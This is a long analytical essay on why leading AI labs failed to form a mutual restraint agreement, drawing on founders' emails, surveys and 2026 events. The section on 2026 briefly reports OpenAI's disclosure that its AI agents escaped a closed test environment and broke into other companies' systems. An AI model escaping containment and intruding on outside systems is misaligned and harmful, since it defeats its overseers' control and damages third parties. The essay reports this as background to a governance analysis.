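One lab that is unconvinced of the danger can prevent a restraint agreement among all of them. If a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, a leader who puts the risk below 10% would rather build AGI alone than join an agreement, however much that leader trusts the other labs. About half of the 2022 survey respondents put the risk below 10% and about half put it at 10% or more, though the question was not about one lab building alone, so it fits this model only loosely. If the four owners of the main Western labs had held views drawn at random from the survey, the chance that all four put the risk at 10% or more would have been only about one in twenty.

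The convinced labs then have to allow for the sceptic, if a single racer is enough to make restraint pointless. A lab that is certain two rivals will hold back, but gives the third only a 20% chance of doing so, can be no more than 20% confident that all three will. That is far below the 67% threshold in the original example.

A sceptical lab could undercut another lab's restraint without breaking a promise or wishing anyone harm. In May 2022 Meta began giving researchers the weights of OPT-175B, a language model built to match GPT-3, because it thought outside scientists should be able to study such models. OpenAI was still withholding GPT-3's weights at the time.

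The labs convinced of the danger could have signed a pact without Meta, the sceptic, as long as Meta was far enough behind. If it had needed two years to catch up, the others could have paused for most of that time without losing their lead. A lasting limit would not have worked, because Meta could eventually have caught up.

### The leaders who were already alarmed

Low urgency may partly explain the inaction even of people who were issuing warnings in 2015, because they could call the threat grave without calling it near. In his post, Altman criticised people who assumed that superhuman AI was definitely very far off, but he did not say that it was close. In December 2015, OpenAI said in its launch announcement that it was hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach. Demis Hassabis, responding to Musk's warnings in February 2015, agreed that there were risks but said that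 the technology to worry about was decades away. Musk was the exception. In a comment he posted online in November 2014 and soon deleted, he said he expected something seriously dangerous within five years, or ten at most.

A leader who thinks a threat is grave but doesn't know when it will arrive has good reason to fund safety research but little reason to accept an immediate limit. In 2015 it was also hard to say what a limit should cover, because the labs' best-known systems played Atari games and labelled photographs, and no training run then under way looked dangerous enough for a cautious lab to cancel.

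By 2021 OpenAI and Anthropic were both training large language models, and both had leaders who took the danger seriously. A pact between them would not have needed LeCun's agreement. Low urgency in the wider field might explain why they would have doubted the value of a pact that excluded Google and Meta, but it does not explain why they did not try to form one.

Alarm can also work against restraint. A leader who thinks AGI is close has more reason to care who builds it, and one who fears a particular rival needs more trust before agreeing to hold back. Musk and Altman were among the most alarmed people in the industry in 2015, and they responded by starting another lab, OpenAI.

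### Whether agreement needs a disaster

Perhaps only an accident would have led AI labs to agree on mutual restraint, since their leaders' warnings did not. The chemical industry's history seems to support this view. In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, run by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, leaked toxic gas and killed thousands of people. The Canadian chemical producers' association launched a safety programme called Responsible Care the following year, and its American counterpart adopted it in 1988. Members had to follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution, running plants safely and preparing for emergencies.

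Bhopal changed chemical companies' incentives more than their knowledge, since they already knew their products could kill. After the accident, the public distrusted even companies unconnected to Union Carbide, and legislators were preparing new rules for the whole industry. Each company therefore had a stake in its competitors' safety. No AI accident before 2023 had put the labs in that position.

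Even so, the disaster produced a weak agreement. The American association made participation a condition of membership, but in the early years it did not require outside inspection or penalise companies that fell short. The management scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared American chemical companies in 2000 and found that members of Responsible Care had been improving their environmental performance more slowly than non-members.

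Biologists agreed to a stricter pause before any accident had happened. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different species, creating recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a type of bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues objected that the bacterium might escape and infect people. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to defer experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. Researchers are generally thought to have complied until the Asilomar meeting of February 1975, which replaced the pause with safety precautions matched to the risk of each experiment. In 1976 the US National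 Institutes of Health made rules of this kind a condition of its grants.

Berg's group acted before any disaster because the danger was already close and specific. Laboratories could have done the experiments within months, and the scientists themselves were the people most likely to fall ill first. The letter described the work to be paused precisely enough for researchers to know whether a planned experiment was covered. The pause was also easy to follow, because it lasted about seven months and most of the scientists worked at universities and had no product to delay. Genentech, one of the first companies to build a business on the technique, did not open until 1976.

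AI labs before 2023 were in almost the opposite situation. Most people thought the danger was decades away, nobody had identified an experiment to defer, and the labs' owners expected to make money from the work. An accident could have made the danger seem closer, but it would not have reduced what the labs stood to lose by holding back.

### What happened when the danger seemed near

By the summer of 2026, few people at the frontier labs still thought the danger was remote. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause development. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of at least two other companies.

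A week later, employees of several labs published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It described "a real risk" that AI would soon improve faster than people could understand or control it, because AI systems were close to automating AI research. The signatories wrote that society might need a way to gain time, but that competition pressed every company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for setting the pace of automated AI development.

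One early version of the statement listed 1,171 signatories, and the count had reached 1,324 when the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it. Amodei signed as Anthropic's chief executive, along with several of the company's other founders. Other signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Meta had once been the lab most likely to spoil a pact, but LeCun had left by then, and Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, signed and warned of "unprecedented social and safety risks".

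The statement helped with one part of the problem. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had since moved to the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because it established common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. A lab that knows its rivals are worried can think them more likely to hold back. But the statement was a request from employees to a government, and no lab had promised anything to another. It set no limit and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had spoken to many of the signatories and told Nolan (2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) that they did not want a pause, only the option of one later.

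Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs went further in September and endorsed a slower pace of development. The accord they signed at the White House on 29 September was much milder. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, list its main terms as internal controls, an independent auditor to assess them, and a board committee at each company to read the auditors' reports. The accord was voluntary, and President Trump called it "morally binding". It passes the first of the five tests for a mutual restraint agreement, since rivals were parties to it. The auditors might have partly met the fourth, but none of those terms limits the pace of development or makes one company's duty depend on another's.

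Other obstacles were therefore strong enough to prevent a binding pact in 2026, even though urgency was high. Low urgency could still have been enough by itself to prevent an agreement before 2023.

Some of those obstacles had grown by 2026. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that roughly 40% of the US stock market depended on expectations about AI, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the country could not pause because China would not. Winning the race had become more valuable as the fear of disaster grew. In 2016 the labs would have given up far less by agreeing to a pact, but hardly anyone thought they needed one.

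## How each new lab was founded on distrust of the last

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic took the dangers of AI seriously, and each group doubted that an existing lab would handle them well. OpenAI's founders did not want Google to control AGI, while Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI and disagreed with its leaders. Because they shared a concern about these dangers, they could have tried to make an agreement, but both groups started a competitor instead.

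### What a new lab does to trust

Each new lab added another party that could break an agreement. Before OpenAI was founded, Google and Facebook owned all the main Western labs, and each had to be 67% confident that the other would hold back to meet the original trust threshold. If one lab racing ahead is enough to end restraint, the confidence needed in each rival rose to about 82% when OpenAI was founded and to 87% when Anthropic was.

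Lost trust can hurt the chances of mutual restraint more than an extra competitor does. A lab that is 90% sure that each of three rivals will hold back is 73% sure that all three will, which is enough for it to hold back too. A lab that is 70% sure of each rival is only 49% sure that two will both hold back, and 34% sure that three will.

When founders open a lab to stop a rival from winning, they reveal their distrust, and the rival has less reason to expect restraint from them. Experienced researchers are scarce, so the founders hire from the labs they distrust, where people who already have doubts are the easiest to recruit. The new lab fills with people who share the founders' suspicion, and the old one loses some of the staff most likely to argue for caution.

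### Hassabis's hope for a single project

Demis Hassabis had hoped to avoid a race. He imagined gathering an elite group of scientists at a secluded research centre to build safe superhuman AI, according to Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, as quoted in the LessWrong post *Book review*. One model for the plan was the Manhattan Project.

A single project has no competitor to outrun, so it can take as long as safety requires. But it also gives its leaders enormous power, and outsiders have to trust them, which Elon Musk did not. He had invested in DeepMind after Hassabis warned him that dangerous machines could follow human colonists to Mars. According to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), he wanted to be closer to the technology's creation. When Google was preparing to buy the company, Musk urged Hassabis to refuse. Walter Isaacson's biography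 of Musk, as reported by Fortune (2023), says he told Hassabis that "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry", referring to Larry Page, Google's co-founder and then chief executive. Musk tried to buy DeepMind himself, but Hassabis chose Google, mainly for its computing power.

Musk and Page had been friends for years before they fell out at one of Musk's birthday parties. Page predicted that people would merge with intelligent machines and that the best of many kinds of intelligence would win. When Musk objected that the machines would destroy humanity, Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life. In April 2026, at the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk testified that this insult was the reason OpenAI exists (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*).

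The dates make it hard to accept that the insult led to OpenAI. Metz and his co-authors place the argument in July 2015, while Isaacson describes a similar one at Musk's birthday in 2013. If 2015 is right, the plan for OpenAI came before the insult. If 2013 is right, Musk did nothing about a new lab for two years, until Sam Altman suggested one.

In a message dated 25 May 2015, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman wrote that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed that Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he ran, start a "Manhattan Project for AI".

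In the email, Altman considered stopping AI everywhere and beating Google to it. Neither the email nor his fuller plan of 24 June mentioned asking Google to agree on precautions. The plan named five people to decide how the technology should be used: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, and the technology billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. None of them worked at Google or DeepMind. Altman did support regulation and had a public letter on the subject in hand, but he wanted to get the lab going before releasing it. Musk replied that he agreed with everything.

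### The safety board meeting at SpaceX

Seven weeks later, on 14 August 2015, DeepMind's safety board met for the first time, in a conference room next to Musk's office at SpaceX, his rocket company. DeepMind's founders had insisted on an independent board when they sold to Google because they too worried about what a large company might do with AGI. *Ego, Fear and Money* (2023), ABS News Service's reprint of the longer text of the New York Times story by Metz and his co-authors, lists several attendees. Google sent Page, his co-founder Sergey Brin and its chairman, Eric Schmidt. The outsiders included Musk, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival.

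The meeting was a rare chance to reach an understanding, because it brought together the founders and owners of DeepMind, the leading lab, and two men who would soon fund its main challenger. DeepMind's founders reported that they were pressing ahead and knew the technology carried serious risks. Mustafa Suleyman then gave a talk called "The Pitchforkers Are Coming". He warned that AI could spread disinformation and that the public would accuse Google of taking people's jobs, and he argued that the company would have to share its wealth through a universal basic income. Musk agreed with him. Schmidt thought the worries were completely overblown, and Page expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed.

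The meeting ended without agreement, and the board never met again. The Times describes an argument about jobs and money. It mentions no proposal to limit DeepMind's research, let alone one that a second lab might have matched.

OpenAI announced its existence in December, with Musk and Hoffman among its backers. Hassabis was furious. In Mallaby's account, Hassabis had invited both men in good faith, and they had used what they heard about DeepMind's plans to "double-cross" him. The emails support only part of this complaint. Musk had endorsed Altman's plan in June, so he did not get the idea from the August meeting, but he did sit on DeepMind's safety board while already planning a competitor. It is unclear what he or Hoffman learned there that helped OpenAI.

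DeepMind told a small group of outsiders about its plans, and two of them went on to back a rival. DeepMind's leaders learned from this that openness could hurt the company, but any serious agreement would have required labs to tell each other something about their plans.

### Recruits and counteroffers

OpenAI's founders described their purpose in different ways. Greg Brockman, who became its chief technology officer, wrote to Musk in November 2015 that he hoped to enter the field as "a neutral group" and work with others. That month, Musk suggested calling the lab Freemind, the opposite of what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". Field summarises that exchange among the court exhibits in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*.

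It was difficult for OpenAI to stay neutral when it needed its rivals' staff. Its most valuable recruit was Ilya Sutskever, a leading Google researcher who became its chief scientist. According to Isaacson, OpenAI offered Sutskever a salary of $1.9 million, and Musk said Page felt betrayed and was angry with him for personally recruiting Sutskever.

On 11 December, hours before the launch, Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" the next day "to try to kill it". He wrote that DeepMind's people had been cornering recruits at the field's main conference. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised salaries by $100,000 each and asked the founding team to promise to ignore all counteroffers.

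Altman's information about DeepMind's bidding was second-hand, and companies normally bid to keep scarce researchers, but he described it as preparation for war. He also reported that OpenAI's recruits were joking that DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. After such a launch, OpenAI's staff would not have been inclined to trust a promise from DeepMind.

Hassabis nevertheless emailed Musk on 2 January 2016, congratulating him on a rocket landing and then questioning OpenAI's promise to publish its research openly. He argued that open publication would not solve the safety problem and might increase the danger, linked to an essay making the case, and asked for Musk's counter-arguments. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the thread, which lists Hassabis as the sender.

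Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues. Within an hour, Sutskever replied to the group that it would make sense to be less open as the lab got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered, "Yup." OpenAI's leaders had privately accepted much of Hassabis's argument, but the published thread contains no reply to him. In March, Brockman prepared an answer for a magazine acknowledging that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately, so OpenAI did not keep this view secret for long. Even so, a sincere reply in January would have taken Musk little effort and might have shown Hassabis that they agreed on something important.

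### The fear of an "AGI dictatorship"

Musk's distrust grew after the launch. In February 2016 he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress, and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world" philosophy. According to AI Directory, Brockman later testified that Musk was "fixated" on Hassabis and once asked over dinner whether Hassabis was evil. Mallaby found that Musk called Hassabis an evil genius and cited his past work on a computer game called *Evil Genius* as evidence.

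In an April 2016 email, Musk wrote that AI was a double-edged technology whose power should be widely distributed, and that he and his partners had created OpenAI to keep any one company or person from controlling the technology. OpenAI's side of the argument with DeepMind was that a single project might be safer from a race, but nobody outside could correct its leaders if they went wrong.

The following year OpenAI's founders had to apply that principle to themselves. They had decided that the non-profit could not raise enough money to build AGI, and they began negotiating the terms of a for-profit company. Musk asked for a majority of the shares, initial control and the post of chief executive, according to OpenAI (2024), which published many of the messages to defend itself against his lawsuit. In August 2017 Shivon Zilis, an associate of Musk's who acted as go-between, recorded Brockman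 and Sutskever's one non-negotiable condition: an "ironclad" agreement that no one person would have absolute control of AGI, with power distributed after the first two or three years.

Musk wanted the right to appoint four directors at first, but he said he expected the board to grow to about 16, which would reduce his influence to 25%. Brockman and Sutskever doubted he would keep to this. On 20 September they wrote to him that he would probably choose to keep absolute control once the company made real progress, "despite current intent to the contrary". They reminded him that he feared Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", said they shared that fear, and argued that it was therefore a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose.

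The same message said its senders did not understand why Altman wanted so badly to be chief executive, and asked him whether AGI was really his main motivation. Musk answered that discussions were over. Two days later, according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, Zilis reported that Altman had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever.

This negotiation took place inside one lab and got as far as written proposals for shares, board seats and dates. The four founders all feared Google and wanted OpenAI to succeed, and Brockman and Sutskever offered to give up their equity if that would keep Musk. They still could not agree on who should control AGI, and Hassabis and Musk would have found it harder to reach an agreement.

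Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. Zilis then texted him to ask whether she should stay close to OpenAI to keep information flowing, adding that the "trust game" was about to get tricky. He told her to stay "close and friendly", and said he would try to move three or four OpenAI employees to Tesla. She also urged him to find a way to slow Hassabis down, which she considered essential to a good future. Musk doubted that he could. Zilis wanted restraint from DeepMind, but in Field's account of the exchange, neither she nor Musk suggested that he or OpenAI offer any in return.

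### From OpenAI to Anthropic

Dario Amodei attended the 2015 dinner at which Musk, Altman and several researchers discussed the lab that became OpenAI. By 2020 he was its vice-president of research and led the work on GPT-3. He left at the end of that year, and Anthropic opened in 2021 with about 15 engineers and scientists. Its founders included Daniela Amodei, who had run safety and policy at OpenAI; Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director; Tom Brown, who had led the engineering of GPT-3; and Chris Olah, who studied how to interpret the inner workings of neural networks. Amanda Askell also left OpenAI to join them. She and Clark had both thought hard about how to avoid a race. In 2019 she co-wrote the paper that modelled restraint as a game between two companies, and she and Clark wrote OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* with a third author.

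Accounts differ on why they left. Five people familiar with the matter told Metz and colleagues that Amodei thought the Microsoft investment was making OpenAI too commercial, and that he and others asked the board to remove Altman and left after it did not. In the fuller version of the story, an Anthropic spokeswoman denied this, saying the founders had not tried to remove Altman, had decided for themselves to start a company, and had negotiated their exit over several weeks.

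Amodei has since described the split several times. In a 2023 interview he said his group had believed strongly that models would keep improving as developers used more computing power, and that this made separate work on safety necessary. In 2024 he denied that the Microsoft deal was the reason and said it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision when you could pursue your own with people you trusted. In 2025 he said a company's leaders must be honest and have sincere motives, or its employees end up contributing to something bad. By then he was running one of OpenAI's largest competitors, so he had reason to emphasize the contrast between the two companies.

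OpenAI described the departures in friendlier terms. Its December 2020 announcement said the group planned a project focused less on products and more on research. Altman thanked Amodei and looked forward to working with the new lab for years to come. Amodei told his colleagues that they all shared the goal of safe AGI and had a duty to work together.

Those statements make it harder to explain why the labs had no agreement in 2021 and 2022. If the two men meant what they said, distrust was not much of an obstacle, and something else must have kept them from agreeing on common precautions. If they were being polite, the public record from 2020 understates how badly they had fallen out. The anonymous accounts and Amodei's comment about sincerity favour the second reading, but both date from after the labs had become commercial rivals, which may have led people to remember the split as more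 bitter than it was.

Amodei has argued that a new lab can improve its rivals' behaviour. In what he calls a "race to the top", a company adopts a good practice, gains a reputation for it and pressures others to follow. That could raise standards without requiring labs to trust each other. It works best for precautions that attract staff or customers, and much less well for those that only add expense or delay.

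### Motives, competence or control

The founders distrusted each other for different reasons, and no single remedy would have dealt with all of them.

Doubts about competence were the easiest to address, because labs can settle some of them with evidence, joint research or shared tests. Hassabis thought OpenAI's policy on openness was dangerous, and he asked for arguments. Sutskever replied quickly, which suggests that a few more emails might have narrowed their disagreement. Amodei's complaint that scaling needed more safety work alongside it was also partly about competence, but he had already spent years making that case inside OpenAI.

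Musk's quarrel with Page was about motives. If Page really would not have minded machines replacing people, he would have had little reason of his own to keep a promise to slow down. Talks could not have reassured Musk, since a candid conversation had alarmed him in the first place. He would have needed an agreement with inspections and penalties. But Page, whose company owned DeepMind, did not run the lab. Its founder, Hassabis, had taken the risks seriously before Musk did. Musk treated Hassabis as a threat too, on much weaker evidence than he had about Page.

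The most common fear in the messages is about control. Brockman and Sutskever accepted that Musk did not currently want to control AGI, but they expected power to change his mind. A board that could overrule him might have eased that fear, but a better opinion of his character would not have. OpenAI's founders wanted the same kind of protection against Google, and their solution was to have several strong labs. In his March 2016 answer to the magazine, Brockman argued that many AI systems of about equal ability could keep any one bad actor in check.

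OpenAI's founders had created the lab to end DeepMind's lead, which gave them a reason to oppose a limit on pace. OpenAI was far behind, so if both labs had stopped or slowed equally, DeepMind would have stayed ahead. The founders would have had grounds to refuse such a pact even if they had been certain that DeepMind would honour it. Common precautions, such as testing a model before release, need not have preserved anyone's lead, so fear of control explains their absence much less well.

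In the terms of the race models, much of this was enmity, meaning that the founders thought it would be terrible for a particular rival to win. The emails contain few claims that DeepMind would cheat on an agreement, perhaps because nobody had proposed one. Hassabis's complaint is the clearest example of distrust in the narrower sense, since he believed Musk and Hoffman had abused a confidence. Inspections could have reassured a lab that its rival was keeping a promise, but they would not have made the rival's victory less frightening.

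### Cooperation between labs that distrusted each other

Researchers from different labs worked together, and many knew each other well, so personal hostility did not rule out every form of cooperation. Amodei and Olah had both been at Google Brain, and in 2016 they and colleagues at OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a widely read list of practical safety problems.

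In June 2017 OpenAI and DeepMind published joint research on how to train an AI system when nobody can write down exactly what it should do. A person watched pairs of short video clips of the system and chose the better one in each pair. A second program learned to predict those choices, and the system trained itself to score well by those predictions. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. Amodei, then at OpenAI, and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg were among the paper's co-authors. Later versions of the method helped make ChatGPT possible.

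This collaboration took place after Musk's message about "one mind to rule the world" and before the founders' argument about an "AGI dictatorship". It did not require the labs to trust each other, because both could see the results as they came in and either could have stopped at any time with little loss. Publishing the paper gave neither lab power over the other. Promising to delay a powerful model would have been much riskier.

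The friendly contacts between labs are evidence that distrust was not the whole explanation. Because of these contacts, the labs had people who could have carried a proposal between them, and their researchers agreed on what the safety problems were. But the researchers lacked the authority to commit their companies, and the leaders who had it were on the worst terms with each other.

Leaders continued to found labs out of distrust after 2022. Musk started xAI in March 2023, and two months later he told Altman he was worried Microsoft would have de facto control over AGI. Sutskever joined the attempt to remove Altman as OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023. He left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence, which planned to build nothing else until it had a safe superhuman AI.

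By then OpenAI and Anthropic were direct competitors with a difficult history, but in the summer of 2025 each ran its own safety tests on models the other had already released, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. They published the results in August. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of questions in some tests of whether models invent facts, while its own reasoning models refused less often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's general-purpose models were more willing than Anthropic's to help with simulated misuse, but that OpenAI's o3 model generally behaved as well as Anthropic's models or better.

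The exchange weakens the claim that the 2020 split made checks between the two labs impossible. But it was a modest test of trust, because it covered only models already on sale, and neither lab promised to delay or change anything in response to the other's findings. At about the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to its Claude models, accusing OpenAI's staff of breaking its terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety testing.

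## Whether lab leaders preferred shared caution to winning

A cautious leader who distrusts a rival may want both labs to slow down, and race only for fear of holding back alone. An ambitious leader would race even if the rival were certain to hold back. In terms of the two-lab game, cautious leaders faced an assurance game and ambitious ones a prisoner's dilemma. Better evidence about their rivals could therefore have persuaded only the cautious leaders to slow down.

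### Why racing does not reveal a preference

A lab can race even if it would rather nobody built the technology. In a footnote to their 2019 paper, Askell and colleagues describe a company that thinks its own winning system would be worse than none, but would still build it if it thought a rival's would be worse.

The illustrative payoffs below compare such a company with an ambitious one in the two-lab game. They assume that each lab wins half the races that both enter.

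| | Cautious leader | Ambitious leader |
|---|---|---|
| Neither lab builds it | 0 | 0 |
| Own lab builds it alone | −2 | 2 |
| Rival builds it alone | −6 | −6 |
| Both race | −4 | −2 |
| Choice at 30% trust in the rival | Race | Race |
| Choice at 80% trust in the rival | Hold back | Race |

If rivals seem less than 50% likely to hold back, the cautious leader hires, raises money and launches products just as a leader who prefers winning does, so an outsider cannot tell the two apart by watching them. Before 2023 no lab had promised its rivals anything that would have justified much trust, so the labs' racing is weak evidence of what their leaders wanted.

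Public statements don't show whether lab leaders preferred shared caution to winning, because sounding cautious also helps a leader who wants to win recruit staff and reassure regulators. Better evidence is whether a leader offered a rival terms for mutual restraint, accepted a real loss for the sake of caution, or held back when a rival did.

Even an offer of restraint can leave a leader's motives unclear if it comes from a lab that is behind. In March 2023 Elon Musk signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. He had incorporated his own lab, xAI, about two weeks before the letter appeared, although R&D World reports that he founded it weeks afterward. A cautious leader might well ask for a pause and prepare for a race in case nobody agreed, but an ambitious one with no model of his own would also have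 welcomed a six-month halt at the leading labs.

### OpenAI's wish to catch Google

The private messages of OpenAI's founders contain much evidence that they wanted to win. In December 2016, a year after the lab's launch, Musk told colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that DeepMind was moving very fast and that he feared OpenAI was not on a path to catch up. According to trial exhibits reported by Field, he thought making OpenAI a non-profit might have been a mistake because its "sense of urgency is not as high".

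In July 2017, Ilya Sutskever set out what OpenAI needed to catch up. He estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 GPUs, the chips used to train neural networks, while OpenAI had 600 and needed 5,000 as soon as possible. He wanted OpenAI to have the best results in the field every year and to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", partly through exclusive access to a start-up's chips. Sutskever hoped for a lead over Google, although matching it would have been enough to keep it in check.

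On 31 January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, whom Musk had hired away from OpenAI to work at Tesla, sent Musk a chart of submissions to a leading AI conference. Google had submitted 83 papers, while the top universities had submitted 20 to 30 each. Within an hour Musk told OpenAI's leaders that they were "on a path of certain failure relative to Google" and that without dramatic action everyone except Google would soon be irrelevant. He could think of only two responses, a major expansion of OpenAI and a major expansion of Tesla's AI work.

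Karpathy replied that night that DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, not counting computing, and might now be spending twice that. Its parent company, with a yearly profit of about $20 billion, could easily afford this, but OpenAI could not raise money on that scale. He wrote that if OpenAI kept publishing its research without being able to compete, it might make things worse, because Google could copy every advance and apply it with far more computing power. He recommended attaching OpenAI to Tesla as its "cash cow". Musk agreed, though he thought even Tesla had only a small chance of becoming a counterweight to Google.

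These two messages are stronger evidence than mere silence about a pact, because both men were listing OpenAI's options and neither included talking to Google. However, they were discussing how OpenAI could stay relevant, and a pact would not have been an obvious way to do that.

Musk's word "counterweight" also suggests that he wanted a balance of power, a motive between caution and ambition. In November 2018 he told Gabe Newell, co-founder of the video game company Valve, that he hoped Tesla's money would help "keep Google honest". According to OpenAI (2024), he said when he left the lab that Google needed a relevant competitor and that he would build one himself. Someone with this motive may not want to win outright, but while his side is behind he has almost as much reason as an ambitious leader to reject a limit on pace, because he needs to catch up.

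Greg Brockman's reply to Musk, sent the same evening as Karpathy's, is harder to classify. He proposed custom chips, a massive data centre and growth from about 40 staff at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020. He also wrote that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a close race. Those lines suggest caution, but he put them under the heading "Moral high ground", which he called OpenAI's biggest tool. He also believed that OpenAI alone was on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years, which would have given him less reason to want a pact and more reason to want to be first.

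*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* shows that Brockman also told Musk that Demis Hassabis had originally created the Partnership on AI "to steal OpenAI's thunder". He may have been right, but if OpenAI's leaders saw even a discussion group as a competitive move, they would probably have been suspicious of a proposal to slow down.

OpenAI's founders could not always separate their motives. In September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever admitted to Musk and Sam Altman that they had let the prospect of a financial return within two or three years drive their decisions in the negotiations over a for-profit company.

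OpenAI kept trying to catch DeepMind after Musk left. In December 2018 Musk told OpenAI's leaders that they had no chance of being relevant, "Not 1%", without billions of dollars a year. Altman asked to meet him to discuss how to raise the money. In October 2020 Altman wrote to Musk that OpenAI could not "hold a candle to DeepMind" without many billions, and that Microsoft still seemed the best way to get them. By then OpenAI had published its assist clause, a promise to stop competing with a careful project that came close to AGI first.

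### The missing offer

In the released messages, no one at OpenAI proposes a mutual limit to Google, DeepMind or any other rival, or asks what terms a rival might accept. This is true of both the email archive and a later version of Field's list, The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), which covers exhibits released up to 1 May 2026. The closest Google or DeepMind came was in January 2016, when Hassabis emailed Musk to ask for counter-arguments on openness but did not propose terms.

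Google and OpenAI were able to talk to each other. In May 2016 Google's policy staff asked to speak to Brockman, apparently because they feared OpenAI would persuade the public that it was wrong to keep AI software private. Brockman told Musk he planned to reassure them that OpenAI did not object to companies keeping their work proprietary and making money from it. Nobody is known to have used the same channel to discuss safety.

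One reader of *OpenAI Email Archives* thought it premature to dismiss Larry Page because of opinions he had held when AGI seemed abstract and far away. Page might have become more worried as the technology improved, and Musk could have found it worth asking him even if he thought this unlikely.

Still, an offer could easily have been made without appearing in the available messages. Parts of some messages are blacked out, and the founders kept some subjects out of writing. In December 2018 Altman told Musk he preferred not to discuss fundraising or hardware by email, and suggested talking in person.

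The absence of any offer of mutual restraint in the released documents is only weak evidence that a leader wasn't cautious, because many cautious leaders would have thought an offer hopeless. As a rough calculation, suppose a cautious leader had a 40% chance of making an offer, an ambitious one had a 5% chance, and half of all offers would have turned up in the documents. If a leader was initially judged equally likely to be cautious or ambitious, finding no offer should lower the probability of caution from 50% to about 45%. If every offer would have turned up, it should fall to about 39%.

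In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, OpenAI met Anthropic to discuss a merger, which would have ended their rivalry. Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026) reports that the trial confirmed the meeting. The companies did not merge, and Altman returned within days. The meeting is some evidence that the directors who had removed him would have given up OpenAI's independence, but it is not evidence of his own preferences.

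### Signs that leaders wanted shared caution

Askell and her co-authors wrote in 2019 that they believed many AI companies would prefer to develop their systems with less risk than competition allowed. They worked at OpenAI and knew people at other labs, so their opinion deserves some weight. But they had not surveyed any executives, and the belief suited their argument, since companies that prefer riskier products have no collective problem to solve.

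Their paper's example of Microsoft is better evidence. In 2018 the company called for regulation of facial recognition, which people could use to invade privacy or suppress political speech. It wanted the law to make every developer invest in safeguards. A cautious leader would ask for a rule like this, which binds its competitors as well as itself. But large companies can also favour regulation because they can afford the cost more easily than start-ups, and facial recognition was only a small part of Microsoft's business.

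Altman had planned some caution for OpenAI before it opened. In October 2015 he suggested a safety board, starting with himself and Musk, as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. A month later he proposed bylaws that would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise humanity's safety. These checks applied only to OpenAI and did not depend on what Google did. The proposals suggest that he was prepared to delay a release, though OpenAI had no product yet.

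Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in spring 2022 but used it for safety research instead of offering it to the public, partly because it did not want to speed up AI progress by showing what such systems could do. It released Claude in March 2023, after the gap between Claude and publicly available systems had narrowed. That month, the company wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* that it might prefer AI progress to take centuries instead of years or decades, but that it had to prepare for what it expected rather than what it hoped for.

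Anthropic's decision to hold back a product that might have made it famous is the strongest evidence from before 2023 that a lab's leaders would hold back if others did. It waited while no competitor had released anything similar, though nobody had asked it to and it received nothing in return. When a competitor released a similar product, Anthropic followed within four months.

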